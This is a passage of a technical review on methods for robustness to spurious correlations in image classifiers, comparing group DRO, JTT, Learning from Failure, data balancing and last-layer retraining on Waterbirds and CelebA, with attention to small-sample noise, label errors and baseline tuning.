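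The strong penalty widens the gap between ERM and group DRO from 16.9 points to 63.3. Of the extra 46.4 points, 38.7 come from ERM getting worse and only 7.7 from group DRO getting better. Someone who wanted the best ERM network would not use that penalty. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods by worst-group validation accuracy, ERM reached 63.7% and group DRO 91.4%. That gap is still large, but sampling equally often from every group gave 88.0%, and later studies tuned ERM to much higher scores.

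Part of the rise to 91.4% came from a correction for group size. With the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group but only 1.0 point below in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

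Group DRO also depends on someone defining the right groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by replacing the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. A closely related label can recover most of the benefit, but whoever chooses it still has to know roughly what the shortcut is.

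### How small a difference Waterbirds can detect

If a network's true accuracy in a group is p, the accuracy measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). When p is 85%, this is 1.4 points for the 642 test images of waterbirds on land and 3.1 points for the 133 validation images. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a test score of 85% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 82% and 88%.

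The gap between ERM and group DRO is much larger than this, but many later claims on Waterbirds rest on smaller margins. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, rank their extension of group DRO first at 90.8%, with group DRO at 90.6%. In a group of 642 images, 0.2 points is one or two birds. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report 92.1% for their method and 91.3% for the next best, a difference of about five birds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report a lead of "more than 2%" over their closest competitor, or at least 13 birds.

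When two methods are tested on the same images, their sampling errors are usually correlated, so the standard error of the difference can be smaller than these standard errors suggest. Its size depends on how many images only one of the two networks gets right. If there are 40 such images, it is about √40/642, or 1.0 point. With that standard error, the first two margins could easily be chance, and the third suggests a real difference but doesn't establish it.

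Papers usually print a spread next to each score, such as the ±0.2 that Jo and colleagues give for both their scores. The spread normally describes how much the score varies when researchers repeat the training with new random seeds. All those runs use the same 642 photographs, so repeating them doesn't reduce the error from having so few. Sagawa and colleagues did print the sampling error in their final comparison, and it was 1.1 points for group DRO.

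### A validation set unlike the training set

When researchers compare dozens of candidate models on 133 validation images, chance partly determines which one scores best. This makes the choice of model erratic, but it doesn't inflate the test score, since the test images are separate.

An ordinary random split would make the noise much worse. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set but 11.1% of the validation set, which has more than twice as many of them. At the training proportions, the validation set would have only 14, and the standard error at 85% accuracy would be 9.5 points. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds to compare methods under stable settings, and warned that tuning on skewed data would be harder and noisier. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note that Waterbirds is the only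 one of four standard benchmarks whose held-out data is distributed differently from its training data. The other three are CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI.

The balanced split also reveals information about the shortcut. The background rule gets 600 of the 1,199 validation images right, or 50%. Someone who picks a model by average accuracy, without group labels, will therefore reject a network that relies only on the background. With the cows and camels, the same procedure picked the wrong classifier. Roder and Schweighofer decided when to stop training using ordinary validation accuracy, to avoid using information about the background, but on the standard split that choice still benefits from someone having balanced the backgrounds.

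### Landbirds labelled as waterbirds

Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported in *MaskTune* that several landbirds in Waterbirds are mislabelled as waterbirds because of similar species names. Jo and colleagues identify them as the western wood pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. Someone probably searched the species names for "tern", a kind of seabird, and also found "western" and "eastern". The green-tailed towhee, whose name doesn't contain those letters, is labelled correctly.

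CUB has about 29 test images per species, so the three mislabelled species account for about 87 of the 1,284 test images labelled as waterbirds, or about 7%. A network that correctly recognized them as landbirds would lose up to about 7 percentage points of accuracy in the group labelled as waterbirds on land. It could avoid this loss only by learning the label errors from the few training examples of these species.

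Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels and also removed images whose background already contained other birds. On the cleaned data, ERM scored 80.8% in the worst group, which they compare with the original 60%. The corrected labels alone probably don't explain the 20.8-point rise, because they also retrained ERM themselves and changed the set of images. Their group DRO result on the cleaned data was 89.3%, with a spread of 3.1 points, which is no better than the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues got with the uncorrected labels.

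Jo and colleagues' results better isolate the effect of the labels. They built a harder version of Waterbirds, in which the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test. To their surprise, group DRO did better on it than on the original. They traced this to the three species, whose labels they had corrected only in the harder version, and then corrected the original too.

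| Worst-group accuracy | Original labels | Corrected labels | Corrected labels, different waterbirds at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

Group DRO gained 3.5 points from the corrected labels, more than the 2.4 points it lost when the kind of waterbird changed between training and test. The correction also widened the gap between the two methods from 0.2 points to 1.0. Differences among methods that score around 90% on the original labels may therefore partly reflect how well each one reproduces the labeling errors.

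The errors have spread and persisted. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) lists all three species as seabirds in a task derived from Waterbirds. Hill and colleagues knew of the problem in 2025 but kept the standard labels, which at least keeps their scores comparable with older ones. A class list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still has the three as water birds, four years after Taghanaki and colleagues published the correction.

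### Removing the minority groups from training

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of the groups in the training data. If the training data contain only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, classifying by background produces no loss in either group, so minimizing the worst-group loss does not discourage it. Roder and Schweighofer tested this case by removing the 240 training images that break the correlation, 5% of the total.

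| Method | Worst-group accuracy, all training images | Worst-group accuracy, minority groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Method that uses bird masks | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Group DRO lost its advantage over ERM, as expected from the argument. DFR, which retrains only the last layer on data balanced across groups, fell furthest. ERM also lost more than 40 points, so even models trained the ordinary way had been learning a good deal from those 240 images. The method in the last row, by Chang and colleagues, held up much better because it uses masks that mark which part of the image is the bird.

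Roder and Schweighofer's own method did best, scoring 13.1 points above the method with masks. It uses 287 images with hand-labelled patches to train a second network to separate bird from background, then fills in the hole where the bird was and pastes birds onto other backgrounds. This is a sensible remedy when someone knows that the background is the problem. It also closely repeats how Waterbirds was made, which makes the dataset an especially favorable test.

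Zaazou and Thomas ran a similar experiment with CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models pretrained on images and text. They trained only a linear classifier on each model's fixed image features. When they raised the correlation in the training set from 95% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 61.6% to 24.5% for CLIP and from 67.4% to 21.9% for SigLIP 2. Their method, which first trains the image model to give a bird the same features whatever scene is behind it, reached 91.8% with CLIP at 100% correlation.

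That pretraining used composite images made from CUB and Places, the two sources of Waterbirds. Because exposure to such images could explain the gain, Zaazou and Thomas trained a control model on the same composites with ordinary classification. It reached 71.4%, so about 47 of the 67 points gained over plain CLIP did not require their special objective, although the control had the advantage of training on the true waterbird and landbird labels. The benefit also extended to natural photographs of birds in unusual surroundings, where their method beat the original models by more than ten points.

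### What the network knew beforehand

Most Waterbirds results come from networks that had already learned about birds from other images. Sagawa and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and Hill and colleagues used one pretrained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of labelled photographs that includes many classes of birds. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that experts found 7% of ImageNet-1k's bird images mislabelled, the lowest error rate of any animal group they checked. A network pretrained on ImageNet-1k has therefore been trained to tell birds apart, using mostly accurate labels, before it is trained on Waterbirds.

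This probably makes the task much easier for debiasing methods. A network starting from random weights would struggle to learn to recognize waterbirds from 56 examples on land and 1,057 on water. If the network already has suitable features, group DRO mainly has to make it use them, which would explain how so few counterexamples can have such a large effect.

Prior knowledge of birds is not enough, however. Roder and Schweighofer's pretrained ResNet-50 scored only 33.4% when trained with ERM on data without the minority groups. Models that never train on Waterbirds make similar errors. Zaazou and Thomas measured a worst-group accuracy of 51.3% for CLIP used directly. Roder and Schweighofer measured 31.5% for CLIP and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a newer model that they instructed to ignore the background. Some of these errors may come from the vague category "waterbird" or from the wrong labels, but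 backgrounds can evidently mislead a model before it has seen the correlation in Waterbirds.

To measure the contribution of pretraining, researchers would have to train networks with the same methods from both random weights and ImageNet weights, with equal tuning. Sagawa and colleagues did not train any networks from scratch. Their results are good evidence that group DRO can redirect a network that already has useful features for birds, but they don't show how much it would help a network that had to learn those features from 4,795 images.

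## CelebA and methods said to need no group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, which is expensive on a large dataset. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice (JTT) are well-known methods meant to achieve similar results without those labels. JTT's largest reported gain was on CelebA, where the worst group is small, the labels are questionable, and the ERM baseline's score varies by almost 40 points between studies.

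### Blond hair and gender

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Sagawa and colleagues made it a test of debiasing by taking blond hair as the label to predict and gender as the spurious attribute. *ExMap* gives the group sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
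| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

In the training set, 24.2% of the women are blond but only 2.0% of the men. Gender is still a poor predictor by itself. Calling every woman blond and every man not blond is right for 55% of the training faces, while answering "not blond" every time is right for 85%. (On Waterbirds, the background alone gives 95%.) Gender helps only in combination with the hair. If blond hair looks the same on men and women, the odds that a face is blond are

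$$\frac{P(\text{blond} \mid \text{hair, gender})}{P(\text{not blond} \mid \text{hair, gender})} = \frac{P(\text{hair} \mid \text{blond})}{P(\text{hair} \mid \text{not blond})} \times \frac{P(\text{blond} \mid \text{gender})}{P(\text{not blond} \mid \text{gender})}$$

The last factor is 22,880 to 71,629 for women and 1,387 to 66,874 for men. "Blond" is therefore the better answer for a woman only if hair like hers is more than 3.1 times as likely on a blond person as on a non-blond one. For a man, it must be more than 48 times as likely. A network that has learned these rates will call the same dark-blond hair blond on a woman and not blond on a man. Using gender in this way improves average accuracy, so ERM can do badly on blond men even while it relies mainly on hair.

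CelebA also has only one small group, blond men. Non-blond women break the correlation too, but they are the largest group. *HSFM* (2026) therefore adds a rebuilt version with two small groups. Its training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men and 100 faces from each of the other two groups, so predicting hair color from gender alone is right 98% of the time.

### The 180 blond men and their labels

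The test set has 180 blond men, so each misclassified face lowers accuracy on that group by 0.56 percentage points. At a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 2.7 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90%. That standard error is about twice that of the worst group in Waterbirds. At 50% accuracy, it rises to 3.7 points. Model selection is just as noisy, because the validation set has only 182 blond men.

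The labels are a separate concern. Paid adult participants supplied them, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), and *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) adds that some attributes depend on the gender that annotators perceived. Bell and colleagues object to using a binary gender attribute assigned by an outside annotator, arguing that it reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. Their "firm view" is that researchers should not use CelebA for benchmarking.

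This objection is about harm rather than measurement. One could reply that perceived gender suits this purpose because the photograph is also the network's only input, and that reporting a separate score for blond men exposes a bias without endorsing it. That is a fair defence of the measurement, but it doesn't show that researchers need this attribute to compare debiasing methods.

Errors in the hair labels could distort the scores more, because a small error rate in a large group can mislabel much of a very small one. Suppose annotators had wrongly marked 0.5% of non-blond men as blond. About 38 of the 180 "blond men" in the test set would then not be blond, and a network that judged every face correctly would score only 79% in that group. At the same error rate among non-blond women, only about 2% of the "blond women" would be mislabeled.

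### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) base *Learning from Failure* on two observations. The first is that a misleading cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended feature. They tested this on their own version of Colored MNIST, which pairs ten digits with ten colors. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on data where color and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. A network trained to name the color scored 99.97%, although the digit was just as misleading for that task.

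The second observation is that a network learns the easy cue first. The loss on examples that fit the cue soon falls to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rises at first and falls only later. The exceptions can therefore be found without group labels, by looking for examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. The method trains two networks side by side and repeats these steps on each batch of data:

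1. Update the first network with a loss that favors easy examples, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and q is 0.7. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. An example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%.
2. Compute the ordinary loss of both networks on each example, and from these the example's weight:

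$$W(x) = \frac{\text{loss of the biased network}}{\text{loss of the biased network} + \text{loss of the second network}}$$

3. Update the second network with the ordinary loss multiplied by W.

For instance, an image of a blond man with a loss of 3.0 under the biased network and 1.0 under the second gets a weight of 0.75. An image of a blond woman with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 gets 0.25. The method keeps the second network as the final model.

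The special loss in step 1 is essential. When Nam and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary loss, accuracy on their Colored MNIST fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as without debiasing.

On CelebA, they measured average accuracy over the two groups that break the correlation, blond men and non-blond women. It rose from 52.5% with ordinary training to 81.2%, close to the 83.4% of group DRO, which used the group labels. This average doesn't give worst-group accuracy, because accuracy in the worse of the two groups could be anywhere from 62.5% to 81.2%. On a second CelebA task, detecting heavy makeup with gender again as the spurious attribute, the same measure rose from 33.8% to 45.5%, so the network was still wrong more than half the time on the groups that break the correlation.

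Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on some human knowledge, because someone has to judge whether the misleading cue is the easier one. This isn't obvious on CelebA. Delzer and Bender describe gender as arguably the most complex of the spurious features they studied, since a network must infer it from many simpler facial features.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, keep the idea of learning from a first network's mistakes but drop the special loss and the simultaneous training:

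1. Train an ordinary network for T epochs (passes through the training data), few enough that it cannot memorize the exceptions.
2. Collect all the training examples it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on this set in the ordinary way.

For CelebA, tuning led to T = 1 and λ = 50. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Liu and colleagues took the first three group DRO scores from Sagawa and colleagues.

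| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. On CelebA, it beat Learning from Failure by seven faces, which could easily be chance, but it beat ERM by 61.

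That gain came with a large drop in average accuracy on CelebA, from 95.6% for ERM to 88.0% for JTT. On a test set of this size, JTT classified 61 more blond men correctly but made about 1,500 more errors overall. In Sagawa and colleagues' final comparison, group DRO classified 74 more blond men correctly than ERM but made about 400 more errors overall.

JTT relies on its error set to pick out the group that ERM fails on. On CelebA, the error set contained 94.7% of the blond men in the training data, but they made up only 9.4% of the error set. The published rates imply an error set of about 14,000 faces, of which roughly three quarters were blond women. After one epoch, the first network evidently misclassified many blond people of both genders. Repeating the error set 50 times raises the share of blond faces in the training data from 15% to about 70%, so JTT on CelebA is largely an indirect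 way of giving more weight to the rarer class.

Liu and colleagues also attribute the many blond women to class imbalance, and they found that such examples help. On Waterbirds, removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered that accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups seems to matter more than which images the first network gets wrong.

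### Group labels in the validation set

Liu and colleagues used group labels to choose T, λ, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the stopping point, because they picked the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They tuned Learning from Failure in the same way. They then repeated the tuning with average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels:

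| Worst-group accuracy | Tuned for the worst group | Tuned for average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure, CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT, CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure, Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |

Both methods did worse on both datasets without the group labels than ERM did with them. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights, which let the network fit its training data more closely.

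Liu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and show that a small labelled set can be enough. With a twentieth of the CelebA validation set, 993 faces, JTT still scored 82.2%. A sample of that size contains only about nine blond men, too few to distinguish a model with 80% accuracy from one with 85%, but usually enough to distinguish 80% from 40%, which may be all that the tuning required. On Waterbirds, the same reduction lowered JTT's score to 76.0%. A smaller validation set reduces the labelling work, but someone still has to know which attribute to label, which in CelebA is gender.

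### Balancing the data instead

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether these methods do better than simply balancing the training data. They used four baselines:

- Class subsampling discards random examples from the larger classes until all classes are the same size.
- Class reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each class equally often.
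- Group subsampling discards examples until all groups are the same size.
- Group reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often.

Only the last two need group labels for training. On CelebA, group subsampling keeps 1,387 faces from each of the four groups, or 3.4% of the training set in total.

Idrissi and colleagues compared these baselines with ERM, JTT and group DRO on four datasets. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for every method on every dataset and ran each setting five times, for a total of 7,000 runs. They chose the setting and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, so every method used group labels at that stage. The last column shows how far the average fell when they selected by average validation accuracy instead.

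| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Change without group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | −15.6 |
| JTT | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | −19.7 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | −24.4 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | −13.1 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | −10.4 |
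| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | −17.2 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | −14.9 |

JTT lost its advantage over ERM on CelebA, scoring 4.1 points lower. The five JTT runs had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, however, so this gap doesn't show that JTT does harm. Idrissi and colleagues found no significant difference on CelebA among the four methods that train without group labels, or among the three that train with them. The 1.3-point gap between group DRO and group subsampling amounts to a difference of two or three faces.

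Group DRO did 8.4 points better on MultiNLI. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs there, so a network still has to learn other features to do well. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, because the network loses more from seeing less data than it gains from the balance. The other exception was class subsampling, which did badly on CivilComments and which they recommend against using.

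The calculation of the odds suggests why balancing works so well on CelebA:

| Training data | Evidence needed from a woman's hair | Evidence needed from a man's hair |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| Equal classes | 0.55 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 |
| Equal groups | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Unlike balancing the groups, balancing the classes does not remove the incentive to use gender, since a man's hair still has to provide 15 times as much evidence as a woman's to be classified as blond. It raises accuracy for blond men only by making "blond" a more likely answer for everyone. A method can therefore improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA without making the network rely any less on gender.

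*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation, for linear classifiers, of why discarding 97% of the data can help. If the training data are separable, ordinary training places the boundary halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. A larger sample contains more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller class. Among 66,874 draws from a bell curve, the most extreme typically lies about 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.2 for 1,387 draws. For two classes of those sizes, the boundary would be about half a standard deviation too close to the smaller one. Subsampling the classes to equal size removes this shift. The shift also disappears if the data have no tails, because then even a small sample nearly reaches the limits of the distribution.

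Group subsampling also depended the least on tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues ruled out early stopping and strong penalties on large weights, its average fell by 1.5 points, compared with 9.9 for JTT and 10.3 for group DRO. They concluded that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. Their table supports this, since ERM with group labels only in the validation set averaged 73.5%, while group DRO with group labels only in the training set averaged 65.6%.

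### Five scores for the same baseline

Liu and colleagues reported a gain of 33.9 points for JTT over ERM on CelebA, and Idrissi and colleagues a loss of 4.1. Most of this difference comes from ERM, which scored 32.5 points higher in the second study, while JTT scored 5.5 points lower. Other studies disagree about ERM just as widely:

| Study | Settings tried for ERM | How the model was chosen | Worst-group accuracy |
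|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard training | Standard penalty | Fixed at 50 epochs | 41.1% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, final comparison | 3 penalty strengths | Worst-group validation accuracy | 47.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 | Worst-group validation accuracy | 47.2% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 50 | Worst-group validation accuracy | 79.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 | Worst-class validation accuracy | 57.6% |

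Training length had a large effect in Sagawa and colleagues' study, where the same settings gave 25.0% after one epoch and 41.1% after 50. But training length can't explain the score of 79.7%, because Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM runs stopped after about 40 epochs on average. The selection rule can't explain it either, because ERM gained only 6.7 points when Sagawa and colleagues selected by worst-group accuracy.

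The range of settings is the more likely explanation, because the earlier comparisons probably never tried ERM with settings that suited it. Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and weight penalty from Sagawa and colleagues. They paired the strongest penalty, 0.1, only with a learning rate of 0.00001. Idrissi and colleagues' best setting combined the same penalty with a learning rate ten times higher. Their five best ERM settings all used that penalty and scored between 75.4% and 80.8%.

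Yang and colleagues' score of 57.6% reflects a smaller search and a different selection rule. They chose the model without group labels, while Idrissi and colleagues had group labels for the whole validation set. Researchers should therefore compare a new method only with an ERM baseline that used the same labels and a similar search.

A weak baseline can make a modest method look useful. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* reports 45% accuracy on blond men for ERM, and a 9% improvement for its new method over a version of group DRO that scored about the same as ERM. That would leave the new method more than 20 points below Idrissi and colleagues' ERM, though they tuned theirs with a thorough hyperparameter search.

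### No group labels anywhere

Yang and colleagues also tested the methods with no group labels in training or validation. On CelebA, JTT scored 48.3% and Learning from Failure 53.0%, both below ERM. Sampling the two classes equally often gave 74.1%, and weighting the loss by class gave 69.6%. As in Idrissi and colleagues' study, simply correcting for class imbalance did better than searching for hidden groups.

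Idrissi and colleagues' drop of 19.7 points for JTT came from selecting models by average accuracy. But Yang and colleagues found an average loss of only 1.8 points over six datasets when they stopped training at the best worst-class accuracy. When they also used worst-class accuracy to choose hyperparameters, the average loss across methods was still below 2 points.

CelebA was the hardest of the six datasets for this rule. Stopping at the best worst-class accuracy lost 5.0 points there, and stopping at the best average of the two class accuracies lost 4.4. Both losses were much smaller than the 18.6 points lost by stopping at the best overall accuracy.

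Worst-class selection can go wrong because blond men make up only 6% of the blond faces in the validation set, so accuracy for the blond class depends almost entirely on women. Suppose one network is right for 90% of the blond women and 50% of the blond men, and another for 87% and 80%. Their accuracies for the blond class are 87.6% and 86.6%, so if blond is the worse class for both, the rule picks the network that misclassifies half the blond men. The rule works well only when the settings that help blond women also help blond men. JTT's 48.3% on CelebA was the result of worst-class selection, so a small average loss across methods does not guarantee a small loss for a particular one.

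## Retraining only the last layer

JTT and Learning from Failure use the group labels in the validation set only to choose among trained networks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed retraining the last layer on those labelled examples instead. They claimed that even when a network trained with ERM classifies by the spurious features, it has often learned the core features well, and the error comes from its last layer, which gives the spurious features too much weight. If they are right, the rest of the network doesn't need retraining.

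### Deep feature reweighting

All the layers before the last turn an image into a list of numbers, its features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 of them. The last layer multiplies each feature z_j by a weight w_j and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{j} w_j z_j$$

With two classes, the sign of the score decides the prediction. In a hypothetical example, one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. With weights of 1 and 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Setting the second weight to 0 corrects the error without changing either feature.

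Deep feature reweighting (DFR) looks for such a correction as follows:

1. Train a network on the full training set with ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and compute the features of the validation images.
3. Keep every validation image from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each other group. This gives 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, with a penalty of λ∑|w_j| that sets many weights to exactly zero.
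5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different samples, and average the weights.

In the balanced sample, the background doesn't predict the bird, so giving it weight doesn't reduce the loss. The penalty on the weights is there because the features outnumber the images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues tuned only the penalty's strength, λ, by fitting on half of the validation data and testing on the other half.

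### Looking for the core features

Kirichenko and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each to find out what ERM had learned. They tested the networks on normal images and on images of the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
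|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that had seen no counterexamples still recognized the birds when the backgrounds were removed. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned the correlation from Waterbirds, yet it did about as badly on normal images as the network trained at 95% correlation. A low score on the usual measure for Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy, can therefore come from unfamiliar backgrounds as well as from a shortcut.

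Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output for a full image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The network evidently processes the two almost independently and adds the results at the end, which is when changing the last layer can work.

Kirichenko and colleagues' other tests started from random weights. In the Dominoes datasets, the top half of each image shows a 0 or a 1. The bottom half, which defines the label, shows something harder to classify, such as a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half always agreed with the label in training, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then fitted a new last layer on balanced data to measure how much information the features contained about the bottom half. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the resulting accuracy nearly matched that of a network trained on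 the bottom half alone.

Decoding a core feature from a network does not prove that the network learned it from the training labels. The control at 100% correlation was a network trained only on the 0s and 1s, with a new last layer then fitted to the combined images. It reached 92.5% accuracy for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. The network trained on the full images clearly beat this control for 7s and 9s, with 99%, but did no better for clothing or vehicles. Features learned from 0s and 1s are apparently enough to tell most coats from dresses.

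A version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colors gave similar results. At a correlation of 95%, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. At 100%, DFR raised it from 0% to 77.3%.

### The contribution of pretraining

The next table gives worst-group accuracy before and after DFR, depending on where the features came from.

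| Source of the features | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

The scores in the first row are close to group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets. The 41.4-point gain on CelebA again depends on a weak baseline. It would be 8.6 points when measured against the 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues got from well-tuned ERM.

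On Waterbirds, the evidence that ERM learns good features mostly reflects ImageNet pretraining. DFR reached only 53.9% without pretraining, but 88.7% using ImageNet features from a network that had not been trained on Waterbirds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a larger network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger dataset whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. DFR reached 94.0% before the network was trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. They concluded that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning.

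CelebA is much better evidence. Starting from random weights, ERM learned features from 162,770 faces that supported 85.0% accuracy in the worst group.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained the features on data without the minority groups, then fitted the last layer to balanced training data that included them. Worst-group accuracy was 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA. When they used CelebA's images of blond men in both stages, worst-group accuracy on that dataset was only 80.7%. Their explanation is that a network fits its training examples so closely that their features differ from those of new images in the same group. A last layer fitted to those features therefore transfers badly. Someone with few counterexamples to a spurious correlation may get better results by saving them for the last layer.

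These results seem to conflict with Roder and Schweighofer's, in which DFR fell to 15.1% on Waterbirds without the minority groups. The results probably differ because their last layer had no counterexamples to learn from either.

### What group DRO changes

If most of the problem is in the last layer, methods that train the whole network for the worst group may also work because they improve that layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by applying DFR to networks they had trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, DFR raised ERM's score from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's score went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, no method for improving the worst group beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer.

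DFR also failed to improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite photographs, where the validation images were more recent than the training images, so retraining also adapted the network to newer scenes. Group DRO had apparently already found a nearly optimal last layer. Together, the two results are good evidence that its advantage came mainly from better last-layer weights rather than better features. That evidence comes mostly from the datasets other than Waterbirds, where ImageNet features already give 88.2% in this study without fine-tuning, leaving little room for any method to show that it learns better ones.

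The finding also changes how to interpret Sagawa and colleagues' advice to prevent overfitting. Izmailov and colleagues found that early stopping raised worst-group accuracy before DFR but made little difference after it. On CelebA, training without a penalty on large weights gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about five points below the best setting, and the highest after it. Late in training, a network may put more weight on the spurious features while keeping information about the core ones.

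Using a better starting network affected worst-group accuracy more than the choice of training method did. On Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images, networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR.

### Noisy and mixed features

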